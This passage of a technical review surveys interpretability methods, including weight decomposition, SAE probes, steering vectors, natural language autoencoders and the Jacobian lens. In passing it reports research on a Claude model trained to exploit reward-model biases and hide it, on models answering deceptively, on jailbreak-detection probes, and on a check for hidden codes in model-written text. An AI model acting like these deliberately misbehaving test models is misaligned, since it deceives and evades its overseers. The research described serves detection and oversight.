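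VPD's stricter rule also excludes decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate part for every training text, and each part would reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Every input would then need just one part, and reconstruction would be perfect, but the parts would have no relation to how the model works. This decomposition fails under VPD's rule because the adversary can switch on the parts for other texts and spoil the output.

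Such a safeguard matters because the network that assigns importance is very powerful. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Like the nonlinear maps that matched random networks to algorithms, it could perform much of the computation itself by choosing which parts to leave on. Bushnaq and colleagues say that near-perfect reconstruction from the chosen parts alone would be trivial if training rewarded it.

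A last penalty discourages parts that do two unrelated jobs. For a part that is fully important on $s$ tokens, the penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. One part that is fully important on 8 tokens adds a penalty of about 25, while two parts that are each fully important on 4 tokens add about 19 in total, so training favours the split.

### Results on a four-layer model

The model in the main experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues allotted 38,912 parts across its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of the parts in use, or 2.1%, to process a token.

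The table shows how well the model predicts text under different conditions. The last column gives the fraction of the original training that the model itself needed to predict text equally well.

| Parts in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random levels | 2.84 | 27% |
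| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

So the 205 parts do not account for everything the model does. Without the others, the loss rises by only 0.23, but most of a model's training goes toward the last small reductions in loss.

The adversary changes the model's predictions far more. The shift, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal.

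Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but argue that requiring total robustness would be too strict. A model might have 100 idle circuits, half of which add 0.01 to a score while the other half subtract 0.01, so that they cancel. An adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts the score by 0.5, though we wouldn't say the model was using all 100 circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, so the method's central test has no set threshold for passing.

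### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider, sparser one. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD predicted text better for a given number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, and its advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders the same way. The best transcoders then raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD.

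However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Swapping the conditions raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5, while VPD's result hardly changed. The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs, which is a good argument for keeping a decomposition within the model's own architecture.

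VPD also seems to avoid the endless splitting of latents as dictionaries grow. When the number of available parts varied from half to four times the standard number, VPD still used 6,500 to 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from above). The number of active transcoder latents rose almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

A second measure is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in a larger one, compared with only 2.7% of parts for VPD. But parts from different VPD runs often have no match at all, which also keeps this figure low. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a part and its best match was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, although those trained on the final output reached only 0.44. VPD therefore produces a stable number of parts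 but not the same parts each time, an instability similar to that of SAEs. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

### Computation across several heads

VPD's attention parts usually have weights in several heads, but this is only weak evidence that the computations are also spread across heads. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore examined particular behaviours in layer 1.

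Splitting the weights shows that some computations are spread across attention heads and others are not. A single pair of parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, which together determine where a head attends, produces attention to the preceding few tokens in most of the layer's heads. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head", and this model has an obvious candidate. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it, while removing any other part of the query matrix made no visible difference. Another pair, which connects verbs like "is" with an earlier "it", operates mainly in one head and weakly in a second.

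The method also measures how misleading small circuits can be. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts responsible and found that six were enough. With only those six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The six parts still made sense, with four carrying forward the information that "princess" is female and two detecting a verb that a pronoun might follow.

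But when an adversary could choose which of the other parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account returned 150 parts, and with those the adversary could lower the probability only to 0.443. The six parts can produce the answer but can't suppress the alternatives. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem is likely wherever researchers search for circuits by masking parts without an adversary, as a large fraction of published work does. The result is mixed for locality, since 150 parts are far more than six but only about 1.5% of those in use.

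### Editing a part by hand

If the parts are real mechanisms, changing one by hand should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction $u_c$ with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a LoRA, a small correction added to the same weight matrix, to do the same thing. With 947 examples, the LoRA did better than the hand edit on both measures of side effects. With 10, it did better on the text around emoticons but worse on text in general. They call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task for which the model had dedicated parts. The edit shows that this part influences emoticons but, as with edited facts,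 not that the knowledge was stored there.

### Larger models

A four-layer language model is very small, and VPD did badly on bigger ones in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026). In the paper's test, a language model saw four passages that activated a part and one that did not, and had to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's parts, no better than guessing. VPD needs a lot of tuning for each new model, so more tuning might improve this result.

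Cao and colleagues' alternative scored 62% on the same test, and they also applied it to Qwen 3 8B. Their method uses one sparse code both to rebuild activations, as an SAE does, and to select which parts of the weights are on. They argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that activations show which ones the model uses. Their method no longer requires the parts to add up to the weights or to survive ablation in any combination, because they found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. They treat a transcoder as a special case of their method. Weight decomposition therefore scales better here by reintroducing the sparse linear features that VPD was meant to do without.

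Another way to reduce the computation needed is to decompose a model only for some chosen inputs, as *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) does. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) decomposed GPT-2 small for just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing two directions in the first MLP made "basketball" much less likely and hardly affected golf. They also warned that training can write new computation into the parts of the model that so few inputs don't need, so the result may describe a circuit that the original never had. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time.

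### Do mechanisms add up to the weights?

VPD doesn't assume that each feature has a single direction, because several rank-one parts can work together as one larger mechanism. It also doesn't require a guess about what kind of function should replace a layer. But it does assume that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights (weight linearity), which SAEs and transcoders don't need to assume.

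Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, tested the assumption with a tiny example. Take three features in two dimensions, along the arrows $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ at 120 degrees to one another, and a matrix that multiplies everything by 5:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

It seems natural to give each feature a part of its own, $5\,W_i W_i^\top$, which reads the feature and writes it back five times as strong. But the three parts add up to 7.5 times the identity matrix, not 5 times. To make them add up to $M$, one has to shrink each by a third, to $\tfrac{10}{3} W_i W_i^\top$. Now suppose that only feature 1 is present. Its own part returns

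$$\tfrac{10}{3}\,W_1 (W_1 \cdot W_1) = \tfrac{10}{3}\, W_1$$

which is too small. The missing amount comes from the other two parts. Each overlaps with $W_1$ by −½, so together they contribute

$$-\tfrac{5}{3}\,(W_2 + W_3) = \tfrac{5}{3}\, W_1$$

because the three arrows sum to zero. The total is $5\,W_1$, as it should be, but only with all three parts in place. The parts for the absent features supply a third of the answer, so one can't remove them.

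The problem gets worse as superposition increases. If $n$ features spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, each feature's own part returns only $d/n$ of the correct amount, which is a tenth for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions.

Heimersheim concludes that $M$ should count as one mechanism, "multiply by 5", and not as three. The method's output is consistent with this. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* applied the method to a toy network with five features in two dimensions and an identity matrix in the middle. The method split that matrix into two parts, the fewest rank-one pieces that can form it. So the example doesn't refute weight linearity, but it does limit what a decomposition of the weights can reveal, because the decomposition will not list a layer's features if the layer treats them all alike.

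A real failure of weight linearity would be a matrix that treats features differently but whose mechanisms still don't combine by addition. Heimersheim suspects this could be common. A ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so removing the weights for one input can shift the point at which the neuron responds to the rest. In the clearest successes, each weight belongs to exactly one mechanism, which makes the problem easy. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also reports a success with shared neurons, in a network that approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons, but Heimersheim doubts that this network really computes in superposition. He is undecided on whether weight linearity holds in realistic models. A weaker condition might be enough, namely that for any subset of the mechanisms, some set of weights carries out only that subset, even if those weights are not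 a simple sum.

### Modularity and tacit knowledge

VPD keeps the one assumption that every decomposition needs, which is that the network is modular, with different parts used on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted. Their finding that a token needs only 2.1% of the parts supports modularity less than it seems to, because training rewards VPD for using few parts and the model predicts noticeably worse with those parts alone. The computation behind the lost performance might be modular in a way that VPD missed, or it might be spread thinly over the whole network.

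Even a perfectly modular system can represent information that isn't stored in any of its parts. Lewis Smith, who separated the strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis, takes this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a number in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system is disposed to behave.

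Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through future moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because A came out better after a very deep search. In a much smaller version of that search, the opponent can choose between positions worth 3 and 5 to the program after move A, and between positions worth 1 and 9 after move B. The opponent will choose the position that is worse for the program, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. The program has one part that evaluates positions, one that finds the minimum and one that compares the results. One could identify all three perfectly and still not find "A is better than B" in any of them. Removing the part that evaluates positions would destroy this preference along with every other.

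Dennett also has a more general reason to expect tacit knowledge. If a player chooses a move by consulting a board in their head, something still has to choose the move on that inner board. The explanation must eventually reach a process that chooses the move without looking anything up.

The chess example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show that language models have much of it. AlphaZero's search is ordinary program code that runs outside its neural network, and researchers can read some of its judgements about positions directly from the network. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

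Tacit knowledge is a more direct problem for lists of features than for weight decomposition, which is at least meant to describe the process. But a list of weight parts doesn't describe the process either. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits record how strongly one part influences another, not what function connects them, and that nobody could compute the model's output from such a circuit alone. In the chess program, the function left out would be the search.

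The gap matters most for properties like goals. Smith points out that many animals act as if they were trying to spread their genes, but they do this through many separate habits, without representing that aim anywhere. If a model pursued a goal in this way, a complete and correctly labelled list of its parts might not include the goal.

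## Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors on the same tasks

Linear probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering vectors all assume linearity, but an SAE also assumes sparsity and has to learn a good dictionary. If all three methods fail at a task, the linearity assumption may be wrong, but if a probe succeeds where an SAE fails, the cause is more likely to be one of the SAE's extra requirements. Several teams have tested these methods on the same tasks, mostly using Google's Gemma 2 models and the public Gemma Scope SAEs.

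### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was meant to cause harm. The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts looked harmful but only asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

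The researchers expected SAEs to do well on these new prompts because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the training datasets. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one.

A linear probe on the full activation scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it well but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

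The linear probe's success shows that one can read harmful intent along a single direction. It doesn't yet follow that the SAE missed the model's features. Suppose a model has 100 features, one for each kind of harm, and every harmful prompt activates three of them at random. A linear probe can add up all 100 and catch every harmful prompt. A probe limited to 20 of them would miss about half, even with a perfect dictionary:

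$$\frac{80}{100}\cdot\frac{79}{99}\cdot\frac{78}{98} \approx 0.51$$

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the study on similar grounds, arguing that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In the same discussion, one reader suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. If so, a probe fitted to the benchmark would score higher than a latent that described the model more accurately.

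Another of the team's experiments avoids the first objection because it puts no limit on the number of latents. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the activation $h$. For any probe direction $w$,

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat h + w \cdot (h - \hat h)$$

and the last term is what the dictionary leaves out. If that term carried no information about harm, the two probes should do equally well. On familiar prompts they nearly did, with a difference of less than 0.003. On the new prompts, the probe on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained on chat data. The SAE had lost information that a linear probe could use. Linearity therefore survives for this concept, and the learned dictionary is at fault for at least this part of the gap.

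Poor training could account for the loss. Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs missed over 90% of the features in artificial data built to be linear and sparse. But Gemma's activations might also contain dense features that no sparse dictionary would capture well, and the DeepMind experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the datasets. A latent for question marks separated the original datasets well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other giveaways, which also improved the linear probe's training data. The team still decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this result along with other groups' negative findings.

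### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary kinds of classifier. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing on validation data prevents SAE probes from looking better just because a researcher tried many and reported the one that scored highest by chance.

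With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was the chosen method on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They changed the balance of the classes until one made up only 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half the training labels at random.
- On eight tasks, they tested the probes on altered data, such as text in another language.

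Adding the option of an SAE probe did not improve results on average in the first two conditions. Validation scores would be misleading in the other two, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Logistic regression did better on average.

SAE probes improved when they could use more latents, and when the SAE activated more latents at once. Most of the probed properties were evidently spread over many latents. The dictionary may have split the model's features, or the properties people chose may be mixtures of many features.

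How well SAE probes appear to do depends on the probes they are compared with. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report that the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when an ordinary probe could also combine information from all the tokens, so more than half of the gain had come from reading more of the text.

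### AxBench: detection and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested steering as well as detection on hundreds of concepts, which they took from published descriptions of SAE latents. In the steering test, a model answers ordinary instructions while each method pushes it to bring in a concept. A second language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($F$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for including the concept ($C$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

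$$\frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. In one example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), Gemma was steered towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised responsible drinking. Its ratings of 1, 2 and 2 gave a score of 1.5. In another, Gemma was steered towards China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. It described Beijing and scored 0.

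The table gives AxBench scores averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept by training it to make the model produce text about that concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
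| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

These results don't count against linear representation, since ReFT-r1 steers with a single direction and performs fairly close to a LoRA. Much of the SAE's trouble with detection came from the latents' descriptions, as another latent from the same dictionary often detected the concept well. But choosing latents by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering.

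The linear probe's results look contradictory, but a direction that is ideal for reading a concept can be a bad one to add. Take two features that lie along $W_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $W_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. A probe that reads feature 1 and ignores feature 2 needs the direction $w = (1,\ -0.75)$, because $w \cdot W_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot W_2 = 0$. Written in terms of the features, this direction is

$$w = 1.56\,W_1 - 0.94\,W_2$$

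Adding it strengthens feature 1 but also removes almost a full unit of feature 2. The right direction to add is $W_1$. If the two features vary independently, the difference between the average activations with and without feature 1 gives exactly this direction, which may partly explain why that method steers better than the probe. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise steer with an SAE latent's decoder direction, since its encoder direction may be contaminated by other features in this way.

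### What changed in the 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Like AxBench, they used Gemma Scope SAEs, but they found their own labels for the latents. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. They ignored rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best-matched latent-tag pairs. They tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, whereas AxBench, by their account, had used one strength for all latents.

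On several forums, the chosen latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but prompting did better. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with another public collection of SAEs.

The LoRA and SAE scores aren't directly comparable. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the new procedure selected concepts for which the SAE already had a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they were probably easier. The study shows that these dictionaries contain some latents that steer well, but not that an SAE would match a LoRA on a concept chosen in advance.

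Easy concepts don't fully explain the improvement. When outputs were rated on whether they included the concept, the chosen latents scored close to prompting with the same labels, while randomly sampled latents with their published descriptions fell well short. Poor labels and poorly chosen latents therefore contributed to AxBench's low average, along with poor directions.

### Behaviours that resist steering

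Methods that don't use a learned dictionary can fail in other ways. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Earlier work had found that steering vectors work on average for many such behaviours, but have little effect on others and shift behaviour in the wrong direction on individual prompts.

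To make a steering vector, Braun took pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not, and computed the difference $\Delta_i$ between their activations. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Two measurements predicted how reliably it would work. One is how closely the individual differences agree with the average:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

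The other measure is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the line between their averages. Steering was more reliable when either measure was high.

Braun's explanation is that the model represents some behaviours nonlinearly, so a single direction approximates them badly. On the weekday circle, for example, the seven steps from one day to the next have evenly spaced directions. The steering vector for "one day later" is the average of these steps, which is zero.

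Low agreement could also arise because irrelevant differences between the answers obscure the behaviour, or because the model has no single representation of a broad personality trait. To support the nonlinear explanation, researchers would have to show that steering along a curve, or in a direction that depends on the input, works where a fixed vector fails.

Steering vectors made from seven different wordings of the training prompts pointed in distinct directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Failure therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the choice of prompt. These results also mean that a vector that steers a behaviour is not necessarily the direction along which the model represents it.

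### What a truth probe reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether Gemma 2 9B uses the information that a probe for truth reads. The model judged factual statements as true or false under instructions to answer deceptively. Using an SAE, the researchers split the probe's reading into contributions from latents:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

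Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $f_i$ is how active latent $i$ is, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. They ranked the latents by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

The researchers then removed latents and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. When they ranked latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the gap between the first two groups was much smaller. Removing latents from only the probe's list shifted the probe's output far more than removing the shared ones did.

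So part of what the probe responds to has little effect on the answer, although the probe's direction as a whole does influence the model, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking also leaves out each latent's activation, $f_i$. A latent with $w \cdot d_i = 0.9$ that is never active contributes nothing, while one with 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3. When the researchers took activation into account, removing 16 latents changed 17.6% of answers, so much of the mismatch comes from judging latents by their directions alone.

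Removing the shared latents did not make the model honest either. It changed the model's answers on 90 of 800 statements, and 86 of those changes were from "True" to "False". The latents seem to push the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement is true.

### Concepts that move together

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a method that identifies a concept can also change it without changing others. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, the linear probe for each value detected it accurately and was no better than chance on the others. Most SAE latents also tracked a single concept, though capturing a concept fully generally took about ten latents.

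The researchers then steered with the best latent for each value, setting it to five times its highest normal activation. They measured selectivity by dividing the effect on the intended value by the total effect on all values of the other three concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in its training data. For a sentiment latent, the other three concepts have eight values in total, so each would move on average half as much as the intended value at a selectivity of 0.25, and about 15% as much at 0.84.

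Yet the latents hardly interacted. When the researchers steered with two at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), as one would expect if the effects were linear. But each latent can still move several concepts, so showing that two latents work independently doesn't show that either controls only one concept.

It is unclear how much of this the SAE causes. The model might associate fantasy with the past tense even if it stores the two separately, and activations at five times the normal maximum may have unusual effects. The steering may also have used the wrong latents. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Arad and colleagues, who found that the latents that detect a concept and those that produce it hardly overlap. The Stack Exchange results suggest more overlap, because Jørgensen and Hansen could drop their check for an effect on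 the output with little loss of performance. However, they kept only the best matches, which may be exceptions.

### Concepts that every linear method would miss

A linear probe, an SAE latent and a fixed steering vector could all miss a concept that a network encodes nonlinearly, as the small copying networks encoded the second symbol.

The comparisons are also unlikely to include such concepts. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, and Mueller and colleagues first checked that linear probes could read every value they studied. Kantamneni and colleagues are a partial exception, because three of their five ordinary classifiers were nonlinear (small neural networks, decision trees and a method that compares each example with its nearest neighbours). These could have detected a simple nonlinear code, such as the one for disc colour in Othello, but might have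 missed a harder one, such as the one in the copying networks.

Prompting is a different kind of check because it doesn't require finding a direction. If a prompt gets the model to express a concept and every linear edit fails to, the problem lies with the edits rather than with the model's ability to express the concept. The researcher would still have to find out whether the concept was nonlinear, spread over several layers, or linear along a direction that nobody had found.

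## Reading activations without splitting them into parts

If activations did not divide into directions and no small part of a network did any one job, researchers could still move a whole activation from one prompt to another and see how the output changed. That test requires no assumptions about what the activation consists of, but it wouldn't show what information the activation holds. Anthropic published two methods in 2026 that put that information into words. One trains language models to describe activations, and the other finds which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce.

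### Turning an activation into text and back

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic developed the first method because tools like sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce complex output that someone still has to interpret. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds activations from a compressed description, but the NLA's description is ordinary text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made NLAs from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a token's vector would normally go. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description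 and produces a guess at the original activation. If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely. If two descriptions of the same activation give errors of 0.2 and 0.4, training favours the first, whatever its content.

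The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model reading a passage would need to be "thinking about". After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

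The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code hidden in readable text. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A description could recreate much of an activation by repeating the text that the model has read, without revealing anything the model had worked out. This is possible because the activation depends on that text, and the reconstructor is a copy of the layers that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did see some word-for-word quoting, though the limit on length rules out copying a long passage in full.

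### Two investigations

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where a description led researchers to a discovery they could confirm in another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

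The second investigation used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. AI agents with access to an NLA could identify this hidden motive without seeing any of the training data. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text did not reliably help.

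However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. It might have recalled the study instead of reading about it in the activation. But NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, even though their verbalizers presumably started with the same knowledge. This is evidence that recall is not the whole explanation.

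### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved.

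The reward may not penalize such errors because a false detail can still be useful. Naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty, for example, helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false but relevant claims, then unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

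All of these checks apply to statements about the input text. Researchers most want statements about what the model is planning or suspects, but there is no text to check those against.

To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the researchers edited them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related details, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the change was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd.

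The edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that named no particular number. A hidden instruction implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common. But the model's behaviour in this test was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

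Both edits steer the model by adding a direction to the activation, which assumes that the relevant information is at least roughly linear. A test without this assumption would replace the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. In the rabbit example, this replacement had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

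### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, needs no second network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to an activation would change the words that the model goes on to produce. The answer for one prompt is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over a thousand short passages, over all positions $t$ in each passage, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

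$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The model already has a matrix $W_U$ that turns its final activation into a score for every token. Leaving normalisation aside, $W_U J_\ell h$ therefore scores every token for an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as its description. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction corresponding to one token.

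Averaging across contexts separates what an activation represents from what the model does with it in a particular context. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of ten contexts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 2. The averages are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.2 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

An older method, the tuned lens, instead fits a linear map that predicts the model's final output from each layer. In one example, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could reach the answer, "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer from clues that the model had not yet finished processing.

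### A small part of the activation

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions can span the whole activation space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a strength of zero or more.

The triangle of three arrows in two dimensions shows the difference. Combinations of the arrows can reach every point in the plane. But if each point may use only one arrow, the J-space is three rays from the origin. For the activation $(1,\ 0.2)$, the nearest point on a ray is $(1,\ 0)$, which is its J-space component, and the remainder is $(0,\ 0.2)$. Anthropic invited the responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues stress that the J-space is not a separate region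 of the network. The same neurons also carry everything outside it.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions were active at a typical position in the middle layers, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. But this small component had a large effect on the output. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, while leaving the rest of the activation alone, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

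To test whether the J-space had a special role, the researchers also built directions for concepts without the lens, by comparing average activations. They split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped each part separately.

| Swap | Naming an item the model had thought of | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
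| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

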